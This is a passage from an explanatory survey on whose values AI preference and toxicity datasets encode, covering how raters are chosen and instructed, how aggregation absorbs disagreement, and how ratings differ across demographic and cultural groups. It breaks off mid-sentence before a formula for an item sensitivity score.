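# Whose values do preference datasets encode? Rater background, expert value taxonomies and raters' stated reasons

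## How preference and toxicity data are made, and where values enter

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from very large collections of writing. At that stage, a model reproduces the patterns in those texts, including abuse and bad advice, so developers tune it further with human judgements. They pay people to pick the better of a model's answers, or to label texts, images and answers as toxic, offensive, harmful or safe. These raters are also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. A preference dataset contains prompts, two or more candidate responses to each, and a record of which response raters preferred. Toxicity and safety datasets contain raters' labels for single items, and developers use them to build filters as well as to tune models.

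Most such judgements depend on a standard of what is good, decent or dangerous, and people's standards differ. The tuned model then answers people who had no part in the rating. This is why researchers are interested in whose values the data reflect, and in how anyone could infer those values from records that mostly contain a choice without the reasons for it.

### From one prompt to a tuned model

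Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their 26-year-old son wants to move back home, and asks whether to charge him rent. Before this prompt can affect a model, it goes through a series of steps, and someone makes a choice at each one.

Someone first has to choose the prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that for InstructGPT, an influential early model, OpenAI used prompts that customers had sent to its API and others that raters had written. The comparisons therefore left out any question that neither group had asked.

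The developer next samples candidate responses from a model. Suppose answer A advises the parent to let the son stay for free, because family members look after one another, and answer B recommends charging a modest rent, so that he learns to support himself. A rater who would tell the parent to ask the son what he can afford has no way to record that.

Raters then receive guidelines that define "better". Companies normally keep these private, Lambert notes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on tuning language models; OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT is a rare public example. The rating form also affects the data. Early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced raters to favor one response, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena let visitors call a tie. The framing of a question shifts the answers too. *The Perspectivist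 Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which raters agreed more readily that an outfit matched a description than that it broke a dress code built on the same description. The raters seem to have considered the penalty that might follow from reporting a violation.

The developer or a contractor also chooses the raters, and may drop raters whose answers look wrong. Outsiders can rarely check this step because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022.

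Aggregation combines several raters' judgements of the same item into one label or score, commonly by majority vote. With five raters, a three-to-two split for answer A produces the same label as a unanimous vote for A. Majority voting always discards the judgements of people with less popular opinions, as Fleisig and colleagues point out, so the loss does not fall on raters at random.

The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses to predict which ones raters would choose, and then tunes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the same human comparisons. The process for toxicity data is shorter. Raters label a text instead of comparing responses to a prompt, the labels train a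 classifier instead of a reward model, and the developer picks the score above which a filter removes a text.

### Preference, attitude and value

A preference here is an ordering of two options, such as B over A. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a thin concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. They contrast it with thick concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

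Psychologists also distinguish attitudes from values. Albarracin (2021), following Eagly and Chaiken, defines an attitude as a tendency to evaluate a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. A value is broader. Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic values recurs throughout this literature, describes a value as concerning a desirable goal, applying across situations and serving as a standard for judging actions, people and events. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers.

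In the parent's case, picking answer B is a preference, and disapproval of grown children who live at home for free is an attitude. Self-reliance is a value that would explain the choice, but so would fairness towards a sister who paid rent at the same age, or worry about the parent's own finances. A rater may also have picked B because it was shorter and clearer, in which case the choice doesn't reflect their views on family life.

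Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a human decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under several concepts, such as kindness and fairness, then weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. A preference dataset stores only the decision, and they argue that this may be too little information to infer the concepts behind it. The weighing can also fail. When kindness and fairness conflict, a person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal, and a form that requires a choice will hide this.

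In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the reasons that users gave in written feedback in PRISM, a dataset of people's chats with language models. They kept the conversations that the PRISM project had categorised as guided by values or by controversy. Only 11.4% of the feedback attributed the preference to agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy (one comment could mention several reasons). The share citing values did not rise steadily as the two responses differed more in the values they expressed. It was 5.7% in the quarter with the smallest differences, 15.5% and 13.9% in the next two, and 10.4% in the quarter with the largest. The overall figure of 11.4% is probably a low estimate of the influence of values, because it counts only reasons that people wrote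 down, and a user who calls an answer "more helpful" may well mean that it fits their idea of a good parent. Even so, it does not justify assuming that every choice expresses a value.

In the same study, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but for different reasons. The Singaporean cared about accurate and verifiable information, while the Chinese participant cared about public safety and social order. If only their answers were recorded, they would appear to share a view.

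Developers still have a practical reason to collect preferences because, as Lambert notes, people can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to using preferences as a substitute for values, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether many of the answers raters give express a settled preference.

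### How one score absorbs disagreement

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B from the scores, or rewards, of the two responses:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a larger gap in A's favour brings the probability closer to 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices in the data. If a share p of the choices favours A, the gap that fits best is ln(p / (1 − p)).

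Now suppose two groups of raters judge the answers to the parent. The larger group makes up 70% of the pool and prefers A, the free stay, 80% of the time. The other 30% prefer A only 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the learned gap is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. A model trained on the larger group alone would have learned a gap of +1.39, and one trained on the smaller group alone would have learned −1.39. The pooled score therefore shows a mild preference for A, although the larger group strongly prefers A and the smaller group strongly prefers the other answer. A pool of raters who each chose A 62% of the time would have produced the same score. Tuning then pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring response, so the model can favour A much more consistently than the raters did.

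Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call a rater's identity "hidden context" when it affects the choices but the reward model never receives it. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 in a direct comparison, but A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and B wins 70% (40% against A and all of them against C), so B gets the higher score. Without C, A would score higher, so the choice of candidate responses can decide which view prevails. The proof assumes unlimited data and equally frequent comparison of every pair, which real datasets do not offer.

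Comparisons also omit how much each person stands to gain or lose. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly wealthy customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for low-income students. As an illustration, if 80% of students gain 1 unit each when the chatbot drops the topic and 20% lose 10 units each, the average effect is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour dropping the topic, and so does the learned score.

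Checks on the finished model can miss differences between groups if they measure only overall rates. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where one picks an option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities still matches the overall rate of 0.5, but it is off by 0.6 for each group.

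### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

What a disagreement between raters means depends on what the guideline asked them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation. Descriptive annotation invites raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a very detailed opinion survey. A researcher studying how people perceive hate speech needs this kind of data. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to set their own views aside and apply one belief spelled out in the guideline, which is what a social media company needs when it enforces a content policy.

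To illustrate the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no further guidance. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is complete agreement), was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group.

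Members of the control group were told to apply a criterion, but they disagreed as much as people giving personal opinions, with no systematic difference in where the disagreements fell. Given only a one-line definition, raters apparently fill the gaps with their own standards. This was a small experiment on one kind of text, and a kappa of 0.78 shows that raters applied the rule consistently, not that the rule was a good one. Still, the result suggests that a dataset made with a long guideline largely carries the values of the people who wrote the guideline, while one made with a short guideline largely carries the raters' values, however the question is worded.

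Under descriptive annotation, it is hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake. Prescriptive guidelines put the chosen belief in writing, so others can dispute it, but no guideline covers every case, and the people who write it may overlook those it affects. Many datasets follow neither approach. Röttger and colleagues consider this the worst outcome, because the labels neither represent a range of beliefs nor reflect a single belief consistently.

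### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three views of what a rater's judgement is for. On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers and judge cases that the designers have no time to judge, so a designer who disagrees with a label can simply overrule it. On the evidence model, a rater's judgement is a reason to believe something, either about a fact (is this dosage right?) or about a community's views (would people here find this offensive?), so a designer who ignores it makes a mistake of reasoning. On the authority model, raters have a say because of who they are, rather than because they are likely to be correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He thinks a lone rater has no such authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group might, provided the developer has consented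 to be bound by it.

These roles call for different datasets, as the following comparison, after Coyne, sets out.

| Role of the judgement | Suitable raters | Suitable check | Combining judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' answers, or among raters | A single yes-or-no label usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Agreement among raters | A single yes-or-no label usually suffices |
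| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | A matter of fairness; majority rule is one starting point |

InstructGPT is Coyne's main case of extension. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they marked down job candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant comes closer to evidence, because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" and did not filter them by agreement. Both projects had elements of each approach. InstructGPT's developers also asked candidates how well they could spot speech that is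 sensitive for particular groups, which treats them as a source of knowledge. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters in a shared chat channel, and so mixed its own judgement into theirs.

Coyne objects most to combining authority with extension, since a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with it cannot then claim that the remaining ratings represent an independent public. He also faults instructions that tell raters to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standards to apply. Some raters will guess at company policy, others will follow their own conscience or imagine what most people think, and the dataset will mix all of these. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters agree so little, a conjecture made plausible by the control group in Röttger's experiment. His classification rests mainly on what developers wrote about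 their projects, but a rater whose job is to extend the company's judgement may still apply their own.

### Whose values are there, and whose should be

Suppose an audit established that 70% of the raters in the rent example came from one group and that this group's view of family duty had decided the reward. Whether this makes the dataset faulty depends on what the raters were for. If the developer wanted them to extend its own judgement, one would expect a pool that resembles the developer, and Coyne considers complaints about representation misplaced in that case. If the labels were supposed to be evidence of a community's views, the verdict depends on whether that community is also split 70 to 30. If the raters were supposed to hold authority, a skewed pool undermines their only claim to it. Choosing between these three verdicts requires a moral or political argument.

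Coyne proposes dividing these decisions by topic. The developer may decide the chatbot's tone because it owns the product. Raters with relevant knowledge should judge medical accuracy, a community's standards should determine what counts as offensive, and a representative public should decide whether a model takes sides on political controversies. He leaves open how much each should count when they conflict in one answer.

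Even a perfectly representative dataset may include majority preferences that wrong a minority. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose scheme *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) adopts, distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as things a system could follow. A record of choices is direct evidence only of revealed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the affected parties negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills, such as assistant, instead of having their preferences added together, though somebody must still decide who takes part.

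To study whose values the data contain, researchers use three kinds of information besides the choice itself. Rater background (country, age, politics, religion) can reveal which groups judge the same item differently, but not which value explains the difference. Expert value taxonomies, which are lists or hierarchies of values such as Schwartz's, let researchers describe prompts, responses and raters in one vocabulary. However, the categories are the experts' own, and a response may express a value that played no part in a rater's choice. Stated reasons, whether highlighted words, free text or written criteria, are the closest to the rater's own account, but people may leave out or not know what influenced them.

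## Who the raters were and what they were shown

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper describing the people who rated answers for its early models. Both companies relied on a few dozen regular raters and surveyed them anonymously about their backgrounds, so nobody can match a particular choice to the age or nationality of the person who made it.

### InstructGPT and HH-RLHF

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Only 19 answered a demographic survey. Three quarters of those were under 35, and about four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). The published ethnicity categories included "Southeast Asian"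 but not "South Asian", so some of the Bangladeshi respondents may be among the 52.6% listed as Southeast Asian.

The company wanted raters who could recognise content that different groups would find offensive, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic criteria. Instead, it chose raters partly by asking candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, and by scoring their replies to a few sensitive prompts. A contractor who felt confident about a cultural group could therefore judge what its members would find offensive, even if none of them took part.

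Customers supplied about 80% of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model, and the contractors wrote the rest. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. Contractors tagged 7.7% of the training prompts as requests for opinionated content and only 1.1% as requests for a moral judgement. They far more often ranked stories, lists of ideas or rewritten text. Values can affect those rankings too, but their influence is harder to detect from the choice alone. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons to save money, so disagreement between raters can't be measured in most of the data.

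Anthropic's dataset is called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited American workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. They had tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, but thought the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They therefore excluded the platform's workers outside the United States.

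When Anthropic reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the early data. The company picked a "select" group mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The group eventually numbered around 30, about half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk half usually produced 80 to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task and not by the hour.

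The survey covered 28 select workers and 115 from the general pool. Among the select workers, 68% were White and 71% had at least a college degree, compared with 82% and 64% in the general pool. The select group included one Black respondent, one Hispanic respondent and nobody aged 55 or over. The published results don't include politics or religion, which would be useful to know about people judging what is harmful. They also count each person once, regardless of how many comparisons that person made. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can weight the responses by number of comparisons to describe the data instead of the workforce.

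These raters wrote the prompts and judged the replies, so their own interests determined the topics. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the better of two responses. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the worse response. Anthropic mostly let the raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but in its longer instructions it asked for a polite, friendly and appropriately humble assistant and told raters never to reward a false claim. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers and the raters agreed around 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The disagreements could reflect different values, carelessness or responses of similar quality, and nobody can separate these causes using the records.

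### Disclosure after 2022

Developers have reported little about raters' backgrounds since 2022, so there is little basis for assuming that the raters for current models resemble these two workforces. Developers can also have a language model choose between responses, and a demographic table of human raters then describes only part of the process, or none of it. A complete record for a current model would give the shares of labels that came from people and from a model, and the instructions that each received.

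An account of whose values a preference dataset encodes would also have to cover people who never rate anything. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that raters often have little say over which values their labels prioritise, because a project manager or the client who ordered the data decides. OpenAI acknowledged that this was true of InstructGPT, for which its researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

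Fuller records exist for datasets that researchers have built for others to use. Two of these set out to widen the pool of raters.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for research participants. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, and 1,396 of them went on to talk with the models. In the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers matched participants to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas meant to give each world region a similar weight, because the countries with Prolific's most active workforces would otherwise have dominated the sample.

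Each participant had up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so PRISM's annotation is descriptive in the sense of Röttger and colleagues. They told the models to answer in at most 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings.

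Every rating in PRISM has a pseudonymous code that links it to the participant's profile. The profile covers age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, work, country and experience with language models. It also includes the person's description of their values in their own words and the instructions they would give to an AI model. A researcher can therefore use PRISM to check whether people with a given characteristic scored answers differently, while for InstructGPT or HH-RLHF they can find only what share of surveyed raters had that characteristic.

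The sample is less broad than the figure of 75 countries suggests. Each census-matched sample needed at least 300 people, which left at most 900 for the other 36 countries of residence, an average of 25 each. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample "still skews White, Western and educated", that everyone in it speaks English, and that the census samples tilt the whole dataset towards two countries already over-represented in AI research. With so few people per country, all of them English speakers with Prolific accounts, the dataset can show that a view exists in a country but not how common it is there.

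PRISM let people write their own prompts, which makes groups harder to compare. Some groups raised certain topics more than others, although each topic attracted people of varied backgrounds. If two groups give different scores, it may be because they asked different questions.

Community Alignment, released by a team at Meta, covers fewer countries in more depth. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected 233,319 comparisons in several languages from raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its responses, so researchers can measure disagreement over identical text. This is rarely possible with PRISM because its conversations are personal. Raters explained their choice in 44% of cases.

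| Dataset | Raters | Countries | Recorded attributes | Reasons collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors; 19 answered the survey | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Gender, ethnicity, nationality, age; not linked to ratings | No written reasons; flags such as "gives harmful advice" |
| HH-RLHF | About 30 select workers and a larger general pool; 143 survey responses | US for Mechanical Turk workers | Gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education, disability; not linked to ratings | No written reasons; strength of preference |
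| PRISM | 1,500 recruited, 1,396 with conversations | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | Detailed profile linked to each rating | Ratings of possible reasons, and written feedback on each conversation |
| Community Alignment | National samples; ten or more people on 2,582 sets | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Age, gender and ethnicity, used to balance the samples | Written explanations for 44% of choices |

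### When the answers are too alike

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that addresses their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, both groups will pick one of those, and the dataset won't record that their preferences differ.

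To find out how often this happens, the team commissioned a survey of nationally representative samples in the same five countries, totaling 15,000 people. The team wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them in a local language. Every prompt came with a default answer from Meta's Llama model and three prepared answers, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a value dimension. Most prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. These run from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones, and from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, meaning individual autonomy. A person's score on a dimension was the average position of the answers they chose.

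In every country, people's scores clustered around the balanced middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Some of that spread must be chance, because only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these dimensions, so each score averages just a few choices. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. When tested on the prepared answers, GPT-4o's labels matched the intended ones 80 to 91% of the time. The models differed from one another much less than people did. In English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

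The English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, the team took the models' lowest score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This test is generous because it also counts anyone more secular or more self-expressive than every model. The figure measures how far the models' range extends, so it doesn't mean that 41% of people were satisfied.

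The usual way of producing candidates makes the problem worse. A developer sends the same prompt to a model several times, and the answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Suppose a model gives a religious reply to the bereaved user in 5% of attempts. The chance that four independent attempts include at least one such reply is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In the other 81% of cases, raters can't choose a religious reply, so hiring more devout raters won't help. Under these assumptions, the developer would need 18 attempts to reach 60%, far more than a rater can comfortably compare. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature doesn't reliably solve this, because answers with different wording can express the same values.

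Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely in the same set. The developer sends the prompt once and asks the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", with a marker between them, but doesn't name any particular value. The model writes all four in a single pass, so each later response is generated with the earlier ones in context, along with the instruction to differ. If the first reply to the bereaved user is secular, the next is more likely to mention faith. The developer then splits the text at the markers and shows the four responses to the rater as usual.

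With ordinary sampling, 15% of four-answer sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer, averaged across models. Negatively correlated sampling raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so unprompted.

The team also used PRISM's prompts to test what a model can learn from each kind of answer set. They tried to steer a model towards each end of the two dimensions with four standard methods, ranging from simple prompting to reinforcement learning. All four methods worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 models. They worked substantially better with answers that a single model had produced by negatively correlated sampling. PRISM had recruited a varied group of people but shown them answers that varied too little on these two dimensions.

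The technique still depends on how a model interprets "diverse values". Even after the change, nearly half the sets contained no survival-oriented answer, and these two dimensions cover only a small part of what people disagree about. A model asked to make its answers differ may also exaggerate the positions, and a rater could then reject the religious reply because it states their own view clumsily. The coverage figures show whether an answer of a given type appears, not whether people who hold that view would recognise it as theirs.

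### What a record of raters can establish

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave dataset makers a template for recording such decisions, with questions on five stages: writing the task, choosing raters, choosing a platform, analysing the labels and releasing the data. The questions cover the exact instructions, any perspectives that the makers sought out or screened out, how individual judgements became final labels, and whether the raters included people from the communities that a model will affect. The template has no question about how the makers generated the responses that raters compared, which Community Alignment suggests can matter as much as recruitment.

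In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a 2024 review which found that few datasets with individual raters' labels include information about the raters' identities. They add that more such data has appeared since.

Reported rater demographics need careful reading. Díaz and colleagues report that over 60% of crowdworkers in the United States are women, while in most of the world crowdworkers are disproportionately men. In the Global South, the online crowd tends to over-represent educated young men from the upper social tiers, so a list of nationalities can look diverse even when most of the raters belong to a narrow class. Demographic categories may also omit relevant experience. In one study Díaz and colleagues describe, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods interpreted images that gang-involved young people had posted on Twitter very differently from social-work graduate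 students whom the researchers had trained for the task. Recording more about each rater would help, but it also makes individuals easier to identify, so Díaz and colleagues advise extra care before publishing such details.

None of the select workers Anthropic surveyed was 55 or older. A good record of who the raters were can reveal such a gap, but not whether it changed the labels. OpenAI's researchers came closest to testing this. They divided their own contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and had the models predict those of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices had been in the training data. The small drop suggests that no single group of contractors had very unusual preferences. However, all five groups had passed the same screening, so the result is little guide to the preferences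 of people who failed the screening.

OpenAI also hired a second team from the same suppliers without screening them, and this team preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first team did. That is reassuring about the model's general usefulness, but people with very different values could all prefer an assistant that follows instructions to one that often doesn't. A better test of whether the teams' values differ would give both teams pairs of equally competent answers that express different values and compare their choices.

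## Ratings compared across demographic and cultural groups

To find out whether two groups of raters judge differently, researchers have to show them the same items. PRISM couldn't do this because its participants rated their own personal conversations. In a crossed design, raters from every group judge the same texts or images, so the items can't explain a difference between the groups. In a nested design, each group judges its own set, so a difference could come from the raters or the items.

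Individual raters can also distort the comparison, because some people call almost everything offensive and others almost nothing. If ten Brazilian raters each judge 500 posts, two unusually strict raters can make Brazil look strict. A statistical test that treats the 5,000 ratings as independent will overstate the evidence for this difference, which might not appear with another ten Brazilians.

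Small panels can also disagree by chance. Suppose every rater in both groups has a 30% chance of calling a certain post toxic. A majority of a three-person panel will then call it toxic 21.6% of the time, and two such panels will reach opposite verdicts 34% of the time (2 × 0.216 × 0.784). A count of the posts on which two groups disagreed therefore means little unless we know roughly how often two panels from the same group would have disagreed.

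### Separating items, raters and groups

Researchers can deal with the first two problems by fitting a multilevel model, a regression that separates variation due to the item, the individual rater and the rater's group. For rater i and item j, it has this form:

rating_ij = b₀ + (group effects)_i + u_i + v_j + e_ij

The intercept b₀ is the average rating in a reference group, such as young men in English-speaking countries. The group effects are the average differences from that reference for raters of another age, gender, ethnicity or culture. u_i is rater i's personal severity, v_j is how bad item j seems to people in general, and e_ij is whatever remains, including a rater's particular reaction to one item. The model treats the u's and v's as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the spread of each. It therefore compares group effects with the ordinary differences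 between people, so 5,000 ratings from ten strict raters no longer count as 5,000 independent pieces of evidence. For yes-or-no labels, the same sum predicts the log-odds of "unsafe" instead of a score.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) fitted models of this kind to eight existing datasets. The largest, D3 (or D3CODE), contains ratings of offensive language from about 4,300 people in 21 countries, with roughly 30 ratings for each text. On a scale that starts at 0, the average rating in English-speaking countries was 0.89. Raters in the group of countries labelled African-Islamic scored the texts 0.30 higher on average, those in Latin America 0.29 higher and those in the Confucian group 0.19 lower.

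Severity varied more among individuals in the same group than between groups. Individual severity had a standard deviation of 0.64 (variance 0.41), more than twice the largest gap between a group and the English-speaking average. It accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the ratings, while the country grouping accounted for about 1%. The gap between groups is statistically significant, but where a person lives is a weak predictor of how they will score a given text.

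### Eight datasets on one cultural map

Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and standard demographics such as age and gender. They found 1,062 candidate records by following citations from well-known papers and searching the proceedings of the main conferences. Only eight datasets qualified, and none had recruited a pool of raters balanced across both cultural background and all the demographic groups.

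They compared raters from dozens of countries using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots each country's average position on the two dimensions also used in Community Alignment, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. These dimensions account for over 70% of the variation between national averages in the World Values Survey, but that figure doesn't apply to differences between individuals. The map's makers group countries into cultural zones by shared history and religion as well as values, so the Latin America zone includes the Philippines.

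The team had to assign each rater to a country, and several datasets included more than one possible country for a rater. They preferred the country where a person was born or had lived longest, because a recent migrant may have absorbed little of the new country's culture. They trusted nationality less than birthplace, because people with several nationalities may report whichever gets them the best pay on a crowdwork platform.

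For each dataset, they first fitted a base model that included items, raters and, where available, details such as the topic. They then added demographics or cultural zones and tested whether the fit improved more than chance would explain. They also measured how much each addition reduced the unexplained differences in severity between raters.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Design | Drop in rater variance: demographics | Drop in rater variance: zone | Zone improves on demographics? |
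|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Offensive language | Crossed | 0.8% | 5.2% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | Crossed | 7.4% | 7.6% | Yes |
| CREHate | Hate speech | Crossed | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Severity | Harmful topics | Crossed | 1.6% | 3.3% | Yes |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | Nested | 4.4% | 18.4% | Yes |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | One rater per conversation | 2.7% | 1.4% | Yes |
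| DIVE | Generated images | Not balanced by culture | 8.9% | 2.6% | No |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 97% of raters in one zone | 10.5% | 1.7% | No |

Accounting for demographics reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average, and accounting for cultural zones reduced it by 5.08%. Adding zones to a model that already contained demographics improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets. So people of the same age, gender and ethnicity still rate somewhat differently depending on where in the world they come from. But in most of these datasets, about 90% or more of the differences in how severely individuals rate remain unexplained.

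The average for zones depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where the drop was 18.4%. The other seven datasets average about 3.2%. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images, so its large effect may partly reflect the images. PRISM has a similar weakness, because only one person rated each conversation. The four crossed datasets provide better evidence, and in all four, cultural zone added information beyond demographics.

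DIVE's raters were born in 50 countries, but all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Its ethnic categories include South Asian and East Asian, which probably carry much of the same information as birthplace and so leave little for the zone to add.

The way raters are grouped can hide differences in their ratings. CREHate's raters came from Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Africa, and its analysis put Singapore and South Africa in one zone, West and South Asia. Zone had no significant effect until the model included demographics. When the team grouped the same raters by the map's quadrants instead, which separates those two countries, the effect was significant even without demographics (p = 0.002). Raters from one of these countries were more likely than English-speaking raters to call a post hateful, while raters from the other were about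 as likely.

The team also asked whether culture changes the effect of demographics, for example whether women differ from men in the same way everywhere. Only D3 gave clear evidence that it does, possibly because it was the only dataset that balanced age and gender within each zone. Women rated the texts 0.26 points more offensive than men did in English-speaking countries, but 0.28 points less offensive in the Confucian zone. A study that recruited equal numbers of men and women only in the United States would have missed this reversal.

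### Content that only one quadrant finds unsafe

A developer can't tell from differences in average severity which texts a filter will wrongly let through, so Saakyan and colleagues devised a sensitivity score for individual items. They grouped raters by the map's four quadrants, such as secular and self-expression or traditional and survival, because few items had enough raters in each of the smaller zones.

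For each item, they counted how many raters in a quadrant called it unsafe. On most graded scales, any rating above "completely safe" counted as unsafe. Each quadrant needed at least three raters, who could not all share the same gender or age group (or, in DIVE and Severity, the same ethnicity).

They then estimated the probability that a majority of people in the quadrant would find the item unsafe. Before any ratings, they treated every possible rate of "unsafe" judgements from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k "unsafe" ratings from n raters, the plausible rates follow a distribution called Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the probability of an unsafe majority, H, is the part of that distribution above one half. The score for a quadrant q multiplies its own H by the probability that every other quadrant with enough raters has no such majority:

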